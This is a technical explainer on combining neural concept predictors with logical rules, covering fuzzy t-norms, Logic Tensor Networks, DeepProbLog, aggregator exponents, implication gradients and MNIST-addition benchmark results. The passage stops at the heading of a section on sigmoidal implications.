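# Combining neural concept predictors with logical rules: Logic Tensor Networks, DeepProbLog and constrained learning

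## What does it mean to put logical rules on top of a neural network?

A neurosymbolic model combines a neural network, which learns from examples, with symbolic reasoning, which follows rules that a person has written down. Many of these models work as a pipeline. A network called the concept predictor takes in raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph, and gives a value between 0 and 1 to each of several concepts. A concept is a property of the input that people have a name for, such as "pedestrian present" or "this digit is a 4". Logical rules then turn the concept values into a label, the final output of the task, such as "stop".

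The pipeline predicts concepts first because traffic regulations concern pedestrians and red lights, and nobody can restate them as a formula over pixels. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) make this point more generally in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*: people can state their knowledge about concepts, but the concepts are complicated functions of the input that no one can specify by hand. The pipeline therefore learns to recognize the concepts and uses rules to encode what people already know about them. An ordinary network could also map the photograph straight to "stop", but it would have to learn the traffic rule from examples, and no part of it would necessarily correspond to a pedestrian.

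### Two running examples

Most of the literature uses the same two tasks. The first, MNIST addition, comes from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018). Each input is a pair of images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The images might show a 3 and a 5, and the training data give only the sum, 8. The concepts are the two digits, and the rule is the definition of addition. This is a toy task, since anyone can train a digit classifier directly on labelled digits, but it is interesting because the network has to learn to read digits from feedback on sums alone.

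The driving task uses real photographs. *BDD-OIA* is a set of dashcam images of busy street scenes, which *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) introduced with 4 classes of action and 21 categories of explanation for them. Neurosymbolic researchers use the explanations as concepts. Marconato and colleagues cut the task down to three concepts (green light, red light, pedestrian) and one rule:

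pedestrian ∨ red light ⇔ stop

Here ∨ means "or" and ⇔ means "exactly when". Because the rule runs in both directions, the concepts determine the label in every case. A one-way rule, "if there is a pedestrian or a red light, then stop", would also permit a car that never moves.

Training data for such models usually contain labels but no concept values, mainly because concept values take more work to collect. BDD-OIA is an exception. According to *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024), annotators marked every image by hand for both the actions and the 21 concepts. The 16,000 training frames required about 336,000 yes-or-no judgements on concepts, compared with 64,000 on actions. Training with only the correct labels is called label supervision, and training with the correct concept values as well is called concept supervision. Under label supervision,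 the concepts are latent variables, which the model computes on the way to its answer without any correct values in the data to compare them with.

Some labels reveal more about the concepts than others. A sum of 0 is possible only with two zeros, and a sum of 18 only with two nines, but ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9. In the driving task, "go" rules out both a pedestrian and a red light, while "stop" could mean either or both.

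### A penalty in training or a part of the model

Under label supervision, the concept predictor gets all its feedback through the rules, and ordinary logic doesn't transmit that feedback well. Networks learn by gradient descent, in which a program calculates how a slight change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect the error, then adjusts them all to reduce it. If a red-light value of 0.9 is rounded to "true" and put into an ordinary "or", the answer is "true". The answer is the same at 0.91, so the program can't tell which way to adjust the numbers. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) observes that a conventional logic solver inside a network destroys the smoothness that training needs, and that methods that restore it often lose the exact meaning of the rules.

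A designer can add a smooth version of the rules to a model at two points. One is the training objective, where the rules enter as a logic loss. The network has separate outputs for the concepts and the label, and the loss adds a penalty when these outputs break the rules. For example, a driving network could have outputs for "red light", "pedestrian" and "stop", and a high value for "red light" with a low value for "stop" would raise the penalty. Training minimises the ordinary prediction error plus *w* times the penalty, where the designer chooses the weight *w*. After training, the designer can discard the rules and keep the network.

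A logic layer is part of the model. The driving network now predicts only the concepts, and the layer computes "stop" from them, both during training and in every later prediction.

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) describes the logic loss as a soft bias and the logic layer as a hard one. A logic loss adds no computation at prediction time, so designers can use complicated rules during training, but the trained network may still break them. A logic layer guarantees that the label agrees with the predicted concepts, but the model has to carry out the reasoning every time it runs. The layer also doesn't guarantee that the concepts themselves are right. If the concept predictor gives a low value to a pedestrian who is standing in the road, the layer applies the rule correctly and still derives "go".

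### Degrees of truth and probabilities

Both designs get their smoothness by letting statements take values between 0 and 1, and such a value can mean two different things.

Fuzzy logic treats a value between 0 and 1 as a degree of truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* gives "Petr is young" as an example of the vague statements the theory is meant for. Youth has no sharp boundary, so the statement can be partly true even when we know Petr's exact age. A probability applies to a statement that is either true or false when we don't know which. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (2025) makes the same distinction between a vague world and an uncertain one.

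A value of 0.9 for "red light" looks more like a probability than a degree of truth, because the light is either red or not, and the image leaves some doubt about which. Researchers who use fuzzy logic do not always make this distinction. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes its fuzzy truth values as the system's degree of confidence, which is close to the everyday sense of probability. Derkinderen and colleagues call much of this use of fuzzy logic "relatively naive" because it typically serves as a convenient way to smooth true-or-false logic. In practice, the fuzzy and probabilistic approaches differ mostly in how they combine the numbers.

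Fuzzy logic is truth-functional, meaning that the value of a compound statement depends on the values of its parts and on nothing else. Its version of "and" is a t-norm, a function T that takes two numbers in [0,1] and returns a third. Four conditions define it:

- the order of the two inputs makes no difference;
- the grouping makes no difference when there are three or more;
- raising an input never lowers the result;
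- T(1, a) = a, so that "and" with a fully true statement changes nothing.

On the values 0 and 1 these conditions force T to behave exactly like ordinary "and". Negation is usually 1 − a. The fuzzy "or" is the t-conorm S that goes with the chosen t-norm, and it follows from the familiar equivalence between "a or b" and "not (not a and not b)":

S(a, b) = 1 − T(1 − a, 1 − b)

Most work in the field uses one of three t-norms. According to the Stanford entry, every other continuous t-norm can be built from pieces of these three. The table applies them to an example from Marconato and colleagues, in which the network assigns 0.9 to "red light" and 0.2 to "pedestrian".

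| | "and": T(a, b) | "or": S(a, b) | pedestrian and red light | pedestrian or red light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | 0.1 | 1 |

Under the two-way rule, the last column is also the value a fuzzy logic layer would give to "stop". The Gödel formula takes the larger of the two values, so the pedestrian's 0.2 has no effect. With the product formula, the pedestrian raises the result slightly. The Łukasiewicz formula adds the two values and caps the sum of 1.1 at 1, so "stop" is fully true although neither concept is certain.

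The same two numbers do not determine the answer if they are read as probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* explain that probabilities are not truth-functional, because the probability of two events together depends on how the events are related. If pedestrians appear only where the light is red, the probability of a pedestrian or a red light is 0.9. If the two overlap as little as the numbers permit, it is 1. If they are independent, it is 1 − 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.92. The Gödel and Łukasiewicz values are therefore the lowest and highest possible probabilities, and the product value is correct under independence. A fuzzy model applies the same formula to every pair of statements, whether or not they are related.

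A probabilistic model gets 0.92 by adding the probabilities of three cases. Still assuming independence, these are 0.72 for a red light without a pedestrian, 0.02 for a pedestrian without a red light, and 0.18 for both together. The number of possible combinations doubles with each added concept, so the 21 concepts of BDD-OIA give more than two million. *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* therefore rates fuzzy logic as needing less computation than the probabilistic approach, although there are ways to shorten the sum.

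Many rules have the form "if a, then c", and for these fuzzy logic needs one more operator. A fuzzy implication is a function I(a, c) on [0,1] that never rises when a rises and never falls when c rises, with I(0, 0) = I(1, 1) = 1 and I(1, 0) = 0. van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, study two ways of building one. An S-implication treats "if a, then c" as "not a, or c", which gives I(a, c) = S(1 − a, c):

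- Gödel: max(1 − a, c)
- product: 1 − a + a · c
- Łukasiewicz: min(1 − a + c, 1)

The R-implication from a to c is the largest b for which T(a, b) ≤ c, where T is the t-norm. For all three t-norms, the result is 1 when a ≤ c. Otherwise it is c for Gödel, c/a for the product and 1 − a + c for Łukasiewicz.

Implications matter most for a logic loss, where the network predicts the label separately. Suppose the driving network gives "stop" a value of 0.3, while the product formula gives "pedestrian or red light" 0.92. With the product S-implication, the rule "if pedestrian or red light, then stop" has a degree of truth of 1 − 0.92 + 0.92 × 0.3 = 0.356. If the penalty is one minus the degree of truth, it is 0.644. Training can reduce the penalty by raising "stop", but also by lowering "red light" and "pedestrian", and the choice of operators determines how strongly it changes each value.

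### Origins and promises

Researchers trained other kinds of learner against softened rules before they trained neural networks this way. At the University of Siena, Diligenti, Gori and colleagues added logical clauses to kernel machines, which judge a new input by its similarity to training examples. They found that it helped to fit the labelled examples first and enforce the clauses afterwards. The method, semantic-based regularization, used rules only during training until Saccà, Diligenti and Gori (2013) applied them at test time too. *Learning efficiently in semantic based regularization* (Diligenti, Gori and Scoca, 2016) then replaced the kernel machines with neural networks. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Serafini and d'Avila Garcez, 2016) proposed a full logical language with truth values in [0,1]. Networks compute its predicates, and training looks for the values that best satisfy the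 rules. Probabilistic counterparts followed in 2018. The semantic loss of Xu and colleagues is a logic loss, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that a random draw from the network's outputs satisfies the rule. Rewriting the rule in an equivalent form does not change this loss, but it often changes a fuzzy penalty. DeepProbLog, by Manhaeve and colleagues, uses a logic layer instead. It extends ProbLog, a programming language for probabilistic logic, with neural predicates, whose probabilities are the outputs of a network.

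Besides good accuracy, supporters expected three benefits from these models. The first is validity, meaning that predictions comply with the rules, ideally even on inputs unlike the training data. The second is reuse, since a network that has learned to read digits by training on sums should serve any other task that involves digits. Manhaeve and colleagues stress that their model extends to numbers of several digits without further training. The third is interpretability, because a user can see which concept values led to a decision, for example that a car stopped because of a red light. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) write in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* that, in theory, these benefits together make the models ideal for high-stakes uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars.

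Of the three promises, validity depends on the rules and how the model applies them. Reuse and interpretability also require the value named "red light" to track red lights, which label supervision never checks directly. A model can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it follows the rules and gets the labels right even though its concepts mean something other than their names.

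## How does a Logic Tensor Network train a network with rules?

A Logic Tensor Network (LTN) turns a set of rules into one number between 0 and 1 that measures how well a neural network satisfies them. Training adjusts the network to raise that number. An LTN is therefore a kind of logic loss, but it has no separate error term for labelled examples because it treats them as rules too. For example, "every picture in this batch shows a dog" enters the training objective in the same way as "nothing is both a dog and a cat".

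Users write the rules in Real Logic, a language with the syntax of first-order logic. It has symbols for objects and the relations between them, and its quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃) allow a single formula to cover a whole dataset. Serafini and d'Avila Garcez introduced Real Logic in 2016, and Badreddine and colleagues later developed the version that current software implements.

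### From symbols to numbers

Ordinary logic leaves open what a symbol such as "Ann" or "digit" refers to. Real Logic ties every symbol to numbers or to a computation on numbers, and this tie is the symbol's grounding. (Logicians normally use that word for replacing variables with particular objects, which the LTN literature calls instantiation.) There are four kinds of symbol to ground:

- A constant names one object and becomes a tensor, which is an array of numbers. An MNIST image, for example, is a 28 × 28 array of pixel values.
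- A variable becomes a finite sequence of tensors, such as the 32 images in one training batch. In ordinary logic a variable can stand for any object whatever, but here it covers only the objects in its sequence.
- A function becomes a computation that takes tensors and returns a tensor. One of the examples in Badreddine and colleagues is a network that predicts the price of a house from six features.
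- A predicate becomes a computation that returns a degree of truth, and usually this is a neural network. The predicate digit(x, d) runs image x through a classifier with ten outputs and picks out the output for digit d.

Any of these groundings, including those of constants, can contain numbers that are learned during training. For example, if the data contain no features for a person, the LTN can start with random numbers for that person and adjust them to make the formulas about that person as true as possible.

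The connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" become the fuzzy operators described earlier. A sample formula from Badreddine and colleagues, "every person has an Italian friend", shows how they work on whole arrays:

∀x ∃y (friend(x, y) ∧ Italian(y))

Suppose x covers Ann, Ben and Carla, and y covers Dino and Eva. The friend network returns a 3 × 2 grid of values, and the Italian network returns two values, say 1 for Dino and 0.5 for Eva. "And" combines these cell by cell. LTNs normally use the product t-norm for this, which multiplies each friend value by the Italian value for the same column. They use it because its gradients suit training better than those of the alternatives. "Exists" then reduces each row to one number, and "for all" reduces the three row values to one. *LTNtorch* (Carraro, Serafini and Aiolli, 2024) traces the same steps for a formula of this shape.

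| | friend of Dino | friend of Eva | Italian friend: Dino | Italian friend: Eva | "exists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Carla | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

The whole formula gets a value of 0.36. Every operation on the way is smooth, so the gradient reaches both networks.

### How "exists" and "for all" work

A function that reduces many degrees of truth to one is an aggregator. In ordinary logic, "exists" is the maximum of the values and "for all" is the minimum, but both respond to only one value at a time, which gives the network little to learn from. LTNs replace them with generalised means. For degrees of truth a₁, …, aₙ and an exponent p ≥ 1:

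exists: ((a₁ᵖ + … + aₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

for all: 1 − (((1 − a₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − aₙ)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

The second formula applies the first to the errors, 1 − aᵢ, and subtracts the result from 1. This matches the equivalence between "all are" and "there is none that is not".

The exponent sets how much the extreme values count. In the table, the "exists" example has one high value among low ones, and the "for all" example has one low value among high ones.

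| p | "exists" for 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | "for all" for 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| very large | close to 0.9 | close to 0.1 |

At p = 1 both formulas are the plain average, so "for all" and "exists" have the same meaning. As p grows, the formula for "for all" approaches the minimum and the formula for "exists" approaches the maximum.

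The designer can choose a different p for each rule, depending on how many exceptions the rule should tolerate. Badreddine and colleagues do this in an example about friendship, smoking and cancer among 14 people. They set p = 6 for the rules that friendship is mutual and that nobody is their own friend, which should have no exceptions. They set p = 2 for "smokers get cancer", because some smokers in the data are healthy.

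### Restricting what a rule covers

Real Logic has a guarded quantifier for rules that should apply only to certain objects. The formula ∀x : m(x) (φ(x)) first discards every x that fails the condition m, then aggregates φ over the rest. In ordinary logic this is equivalent to "for all x, if m(x) then φ(x)", but in Real Logic the two can differ. Badreddine and colleagues give an example with three objects whose φ-values are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8, where only the second and third meet the condition. With the plain average as "for all" and the product S-implication, the if-then version gives (1 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.83, because the first object counts as fully satisfying a rule that doesn't apply to it. The guarded version gives (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75.

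The difference matters when a condition is rarely met. In the if-then version, a rule that applies to one object in a thousand would score at least 0.999, whatever the network did with that object. But the guard's condition must be plainly true or false. Training can't adjust it, and discarded objects receive no gradient.

Diagonal quantification restricts a formula to matched pairs of values. If x covers 32 images and y covers their 32 labels, an ordinary "for all x, y" would run over all 1,024 combinations, most of which pair an image with another image's label. Writing ∀ Diag(x, y) pairs the first image only with the first label, the second with the second, and so on.

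### One score for all the rules

Once each rule has a degree of truth, a further aggregator combines them into a single satisfaction score. This is usually the "for all" formula again, with p = 2. The loss is then

loss = 1 − satisfaction

Carraro and colleagues illustrate the training with a classifier for dogs and cats. It has one predicate, Dog, and two rules: Dog(x) holds for every x in a batch of dog pictures, and "not Dog(x)" holds for every x in a batch of cat pictures. At each training step, the program loads a new batch into each rule's variable, evaluates both rules, combines their truth values into an overall satisfaction, and adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which is 1 minus the satisfaction. If the truth values are 0.9 and 0.5, the satisfaction is 0.64 and the loss is 0.36. The satisfaction is below the plain average of 0.7 because the aggregator gives more weight to the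 less satisfied rule.

For labelled data such as these, the method is close to ordinary training. With p = 2, the value of "for all" is one minus the root-mean-square error, a standard measure of how far predictions are from their targets. Satisfaction is stricter than accuracy. A classifier that gives 0.7 to every dog and 0.3 to every cat makes no mistakes at a threshold of 0.5, but its satisfaction is only 0.7, so training continues to push the values apart.

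A single score can hide a violated rule. If nine of ten rules are fully satisfied and one is completely violated, the overall satisfaction is still 0.68. In *sLTN*, Rinaldi and Serafini (2026) warn that training can favour some rules and leave others poorly satisfied, especially when the rules conflict. Their software therefore reports each rule's satisfaction separately. It can also keep a separate loss for each rule, instead of training on a single score, and combine the gradients after reducing the conflicts between them.

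Data can conflict with a rule of thumb without either being faulty, because such rules have exceptions. The data on the 14 people contradict the rule that smokers get cancer. In classical logic, a contradictory set of formulas is useless because everything follows from it. The LTN instead reached a compromise between the data and the rules. It inferred cancer for the smokers whose health was unknown, slightly altered the given facts about two healthy smokers, and only partly satisfied a rule that friends of smokers smoke, which many of the facts contradict.

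### MNIST addition step by step

Badreddine and colleagues express the whole MNIST addition task as one rule:

∀ Diag(x, y, n) ( ∃ d₁, d₂ : d₁ + d₂ = n ( digit(x, d₁) ∧ digit(y, d₂) ) )

In words, for every training example with images x and y and sum n, there are two digits that add up to n such that x shows the first and y shows the second. The guard specifies the addition, so the network does not have to learn it.

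Take an example that shows a 1 and a 2, with the sum 3. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, the guard keeps four: (0, 3), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (3, 0). Write f(d) for the classifier's value for digit d on the first image, and s(d) for its value on the second. At p = 1, the degree of truth of the "exists" part is

E = ( f(0)·s(3) + f(1)·s(2) + f(2)·s(1) + f(3)·s(0) ) / 4

Training reduces the loss by raising E. The derivative of E with respect to f(1) is s(2)/4, so the more confident the classifier is that the second image is a 2, the more strongly training raises f(1), its confidence that the first is a 1. The values f(4) to f(9) do not appear in E, so training does not lower them directly, but they still fall because the classifier's ten outputs sum to 1. Both images go through the same classifier, so both contribute to the update of the same weights.

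This example alone doesn't determine whether the first image is a 0, 1, 2 or 3. Other examples narrow the possibilities, because similar-looking 1s also appear next to 0s with a sum of 1 and next to 9s with a sum of 10.

With a high exponent p for "exists", training would mostly reinforce accidents of the random starting values. The derivative of E with respect to one of the n products, t, is (1/n)·(t/E)^(p−1), so when p is above 1, larger products get a larger push. Suppose an untrained classifier gives 0.1 to each of the digits involved, except that by chance it gives 0.2 to "the first image is a 3". The product for the wrong pair (3, 0) is then 0.02, while the other three are 0.01. All four products get the same push at p = 1, but the wrong pair gets twice as much as each of the others at p = 2 and 32 times as much at p = 6.

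A low exponent causes a different problem at the end of training. A perfect classifier makes exactly one of the four products equal to 1, and at p = 1 the value of "exists" is then only 0.25, although the statement is true. At p = 6 it is 0.79. Badreddine and colleagues therefore raised p gradually from 1 to 6. On two-digit numbers, starting at p = 2 gave poor results. Keeping p at 1 throughout worked well enough for learning, but the satisfaction score then meant little. Designers still have to choose such schedules by hand, and Rinaldi and Serafini list a more principled way of setting them as future work.

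To predict a sum, the trained model applies the digit classifier to each image and adds the two results. Addition is therefore still part of the prediction, as it would be in a logic layer. Marconato and colleagues likewise describe LTNs as sharing elements with both the semantic loss and the probabilistic models that use a logic layer.

### The 2022 results

Badreddine and colleagues compared their LTN with published figures for DeepProbLog and with a plain neural network. The plain network took the images as input and chose directly among the 19 possible sums, or among 199 for two-digit numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct sums on test data.

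| Task and number of training examples | Plain network | LTN | DeepProbLog |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-digit numbers, 30,000 | 95.95 | 98.04 | 97.20 |
| One-digit numbers, 3,000 | 70.59 | 93.49 | 92.18 |
| Two-digit numbers, 15,000 | 47.19 | 95.37 | 95.16 |
| Two-digit numbers, 1,500 | 2.07 | 88.21 | 87.21 |

The rule makes little difference when data are plentiful and the task is small, but a very large difference when there are few examples for each possible answer. With 1,500 examples and 199 possible sums, the plain network gets fewer than eight examples per sum on average, and it has no information that 57 and 58 are neighbouring numbers. The other two models only have to learn to classify ten digits. They score lower on two-digit numbers mainly because four digits must be classified correctly instead of two. If errors are independent and rarely cancel out, 98.04% on one-digit sums and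 95.37% on two-digit sums both correspond to about 99% accuracy per digit.

The LTN's small lead over DeepProbLog is not good evidence that it is the better method. Badreddine and colleagues ran the LTN and the plain network 15 times each and averaged only the best 10 runs of each. The LTN got stuck near its starting point and never learned the task in about one run in five, or about three of 15, so dropping the worst five probably removed some ordinary runs as well. The DeepProbLog figures came from a separate publication and a different software library, and the two methods' margins of error overlap in three of the four rows. A user who trains an LTN once should also expect a worse average result than the table shows, although a stuck run is easy to notice and restart.

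The logic more than doubled the time a test step took. On one graphics processor, a step with 32 examples of one-digit numbers took 3.4 milliseconds for the LTN and 1.5 for the plain network. With two-digit numbers, it took 5.7 milliseconds for the LTN and 2.1 for the plain network.

### Asking a trained model new questions

Any formula that uses the model's symbols has a degree of truth, even one that was not a training rule. A user can therefore query a trained LTN by writing a new formula and evaluating it on the training data or new data.

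Badreddine and colleagues demonstrate this on a dataset of 200 crabs with five body measurements each. The labels are blue, orange, male and female. The training rules consisted of the labelled examples plus two general statements: no crab is both blue and orange, and no crab is both male and female. These statements took the place of explicit negative examples. During training, the researchers tracked three formulas that were not in the rule set:

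- if a crab is blue, it is not orange;
- if a crab is blue, it is orange;
- if a crab is blue, it is male.

The first query moved towards true and the other two moved towards false, as they should. For these queries the researchers used p = 5 in "for all", instead of the p = 2 used in training, so that a few exceptions would lower the result more.

The first query confirms that training worked, but it doesn't show the model drawing a new conclusion. With the product operators, "if blue, then not orange" has the value 1 − a + a·(1 − b), which simplifies to 1 − a·b. This is also the value of "not both blue and orange", which training was already maximising. The third query is more informative because no rule connects colour with sex, so the model had to learn from the examples that blue crabs can be female.

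A high value also doesn't prove that a formula follows from the rules. In the example with the 14 people, the rules include "smokers get cancer" but not the converse, yet the formula "everyone with cancer smokes" approached true during training. It described the model that training produced, and a different model might have satisfied the rules equally well without making the formula true.

### Searching for a counterexample

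Checking whether a claim follows from the rules requires considering every grounding that satisfies them. Because models rarely satisfy their rules perfectly, Badreddine and colleagues choose a threshold q between 0.5 and 1. A claim is a logical consequence of the rules if every grounding that satisfies the rules to degree q or more also gives the claim a value of q or more.

There are infinitely many groundings, so they can't all be checked. The simplest shortcut is to train the model several times and query the claim each time, but this can fail even in a tiny example. Suppose the only rule is "A or B" and the claim is "A". The claim doesn't follow, because B could be true and A false. The grounding consists of two numbers, a and b, which are the truth values of A and B and both start at 0. The rule has the value a + b − a·b, whose derivatives are 1 − b for a and 1 − a for b. Because a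 and b start out equal, they rise together until both are 1. Badreddine and colleagues ran the training ten times, and every run ended with both at 1, so the shortcut wrongly suggests that A follows from "A or B".

Their alternative is refutation, which looks directly for a counterexample. The search minimises the truth of the claim and adds a penalty whenever satisfaction of the rules drops below q:

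minimise: truth of the claim + penalty(q − satisfaction of the rules)

The penalty rises steeply when the rules fall short of q and is almost flat when they don't. In the example, with q = 0.95, the search first raised the value of "A or B" and then lowered A. It ended at a = 0 and b = 1, which satisfies the rule and refutes the claim.

Finding a counterexample is more conclusive than finding none, because anyone can check a counterexample by evaluating the rules and the claim on it. If the search finds none, the method treats the claim as true, but gradient descent can miss a counterexample that exists, just as ordinary training can get stuck. The published demonstration has only two adjustable numbers, so it doesn't show how often this would happen with a network that has millions.

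### Software for Logic Tensor Networks

The first implementation, from 2016, used Google's TensorFlow 1 library, and a later version by Badreddine and colleagues uses TensorFlow 2. The later version is available on PyPI, the Python package index, as "ltn". LTNtorch, by Carraro and colleagues, is an implementation for PyTorch, another neural network library, and includes tutorials and the worked examples from the 2022 paper.

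The newest general library is sLTN, which Rinaldi and Serafini released for PyTorch in August 2026. In the earlier libraries, users build formulas from Python calls, and some mistakes, such as giving a predicate the wrong kind of input, can go unnoticed. sLTN reads formulas as text and checks them before training starts. It also lets rules refer to positions in a sequence or a graph, so a user can write "if the digit is complete in one video frame, it is complete in the next". Its developers have so far tried it only on illustrative examples and call for further testing.

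Other extensions also cover rules about time. In *Temporal Logic Tensor Networks*, Mota, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2026) report that standard LTNs can express rules about individual moments but have had difficulty learning from them in practice. Their framework combines such rules with rules about longer events, such as a football pass that begins with a kick and ends when a teammate receives the ball. They illustrate it on small synthetic examples.

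The libraries do not all implement rules in the same way. For "if a, then c", Badreddine and colleagues used the product S-implication, while sLTN uses the product R-implication by default. When a and c are both 0.5, the first gives 0.75 and the second gives 1, so a rule that still produces a training signal in one library can count as fully satisfied in another.

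## What difference does the choice of t-norm make?

All t-norms agree on the values 0 and 1, but a network in training mostly produces values in between. For these values, the choice of t-norm affects both a rule's degree of truth and its derivatives. The derivatives matter more for learning. Each one measures how much the rule's degree of truth would rise if the truth value of one of its parts rose slightly, and gradient descent adjusts the parts' values in proportion. Two t-norms can therefore give a rule nearly the same degree of truth but lead to very different updates to the network.

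### Gradients of "and" and "or"

For inputs a and b, the three versions of "and" have these derivatives:

- Gödel, min(a, b): 1 for the smaller input and 0 for the larger one.
- Product, a · b: b for the input a, and a for the input b.
- Łukasiewicz, max(a + b − 1, 0): 1 for both inputs when a + b is above 1, and 0 for both when it is below 1.

Each cell of the table gives the derivative for a first and then the derivative for b.

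| a and b | Gödel | Product | Łukasiewicz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0 and 1 | 0.2 and 0.9 | 1 and 1 |
| 0.6 and 0.3 | 0 and 1 | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0 and 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | 0 and 1 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 0 and 0 |

In the first row, the input of 0.2 keeps the statement from being true. Training with the Gödel t-norm raises only that input, while the product t-norm raises it 4.5 times as strongly as the other input and Łukasiewicz raises both equally. In the second row, the inputs add up to less than 1, so the Łukasiewicz value is 0 and stays at 0 under any slight change. The network therefore learns nothing from this statement, even though its predictions are far from satisfying it.

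The product has a milder version of this fault. The statement in the last row is the furthest from true of the three, yet its product gradients are the smallest. Van Krieken and colleagues, who worked out the derivatives of many fuzzy operators, criticise the product "and" for this reason.

The pattern is reversed for "or". Gödel raises only the larger input, Łukasiewicz raises both until their sum reaches 1, and the product raises a in proportion to 1 − b. One true input is enough to satisfy an "or", so the gradient now affects which input becomes true. An example from the same paper uses the rule that every part of a chair is a cushion or an armrest. Suppose a network gives a chair part 0.5 for "cushion" and 0.1 for "armrest". Gödel raises only "cushion", and Łukasiewicz raises both equally. The product has a derivative of 0.9 for "cushion" and 0.5 for "armrest", so it favours the likelier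 label without ruling out the other.

### What happens in long rules

A rule about a whole batch of images is in effect a very long conjunction, and small faults in the gradient grow with the number of terms. Rinaldi and Serafini list three such faults: vanishing gradients, gradients that reach only a single input, and exploding gradients.

Training stalls when gradients vanish, meaning that they are zero or close to it. The Łukasiewicz "and" of n statements has a nonzero gradient only if their average value is above (n − 1)/n, which is 0.9 for ten statements and 0.99 for a hundred. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that this holds for a fraction 1/n! of all possible inputs, or about one in 3.6 million for ten statements. The product's gradient is never exactly zero while all values are above 0, but it can be very small because each derivative is the product of all the other values. With ten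 statements at 0.5, every derivative is about 0.002.

Gödel gradients do not shrink, but they reach only one input. In a batch of 1,000 images, the program evaluates the rule on every image but learns only from the one with the lowest value. That image may be a genuine exception to the rule. If the rule is that all ravens are black and the image shows a raven covered in red paint, the whole gradient goes towards changing a correct prediction.

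Exploding gradients grow without limit, so a single update can undo much of what the network has learned. They come from operators that divide by small numbers or take their logarithms.

The usual remedy for a long product is to take its logarithm. This turns the product into a sum of logarithms, whose derivative with respect to each value x is 1/x, whatever the other values are. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.2 the derivatives are about 1.1 and 5, so the lower input gets the larger gradient however long the rule is. On labelled examples, maximising this sum is the same as minimising cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers. The derivative 1/x grows without limit as x approaches 0, but most networks produce x with a sigmoid, which maps any number z into the range from 0 to 1. The derivative of the logarithm with respect to z is then 1 − x, which never exceeds 1.

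### Why "if … then" is harder

Training can satisfy "if a, then c" by raising the conclusion c or by lowering the condition a, and the implication sets the balance between the two. Three of the implications introduced earlier have names of their own in this literature:

- The Reichenbach implication, 1 − a + a · c, is the product S-implication. It raises c in proportion to a and lowers a in proportion to 1 − c.
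- The Kleene-Dienes implication, max(1 − a, c), is the Gödel S-implication. It raises c if c is larger than 1 − a, and otherwise lowers a.
- The Goguen implication is the product R-implication. It is 1 when a ≤ c and has no gradient there. Otherwise it is c/a, which raises c by 1/a and lowers a by c/a².

The table applies them to three cases. The first is the earlier driving example, where the network gives 0.92 to "pedestrian or red light" but 0.3 to "stop".

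| | a = 0.92, c = 0.3 | a = 0.1, c = 0.1 | a = 0.1, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reichenbach: value | 0.36 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| push on c up, on a down | 0.92, 0.70 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.1, 1 |
| Kleene-Dienes: value | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| push on c up, on a down | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Goguen: value | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| push on c up, on a down | 1.09, 0.35 | 0, 0 | 10, 0 |

The middle column could represent a clear road, where the network gives 0.1 both to the condition a, "pedestrian or red light", and to the conclusion c, "stop". Reichenbach and Kleene-Dienes already rate the rule as about 90% true because its condition is nearly false. Training then makes the rule truer mainly by lowering a further. Reichenbach lowers a nine times as strongly as it raises c, and Kleene-Dienes changes only a. Reichenbach's gradient for a is also larger in magnitude here (0.9) than in the first column (0.7), although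 only the first column contains a real violation.

The Goguen implication produces no gradient for the clear road, but it produces far too large a gradient in the last column. The network gives the condition a value of only 0.1, so there is probably no reason to stop. Yet the rule gets a truth value of 0, and its derivative with respect to "stop" is 10, which pushes "stop" upwards.

Denying the condition is often the right correction. Suppose a network classifies an object as a raven that isn't black. The colour may be wrong, but most objects in the world are neither ravens nor black, so the raven label is more likely to be wrong. Van Krieken and colleagues connect this to the raven paradox in philosophy, in which a green apple counts as evidence that all ravens are black, because that statement is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black is not a raven". In training, objects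 that are neither black nor ravens vastly outnumber ravens, so they can supply most of the gradient.

Mixing the two corrections can also give an odd result. If an object starts at 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black", training with the Reichenbach implication alone ends with 1 for "black" and about 0.33 for "raven". The object gets the maximum score for "black" because of a rule about ravens, even though the network now rates it as probably not a raven.

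### Sigmoidal implications

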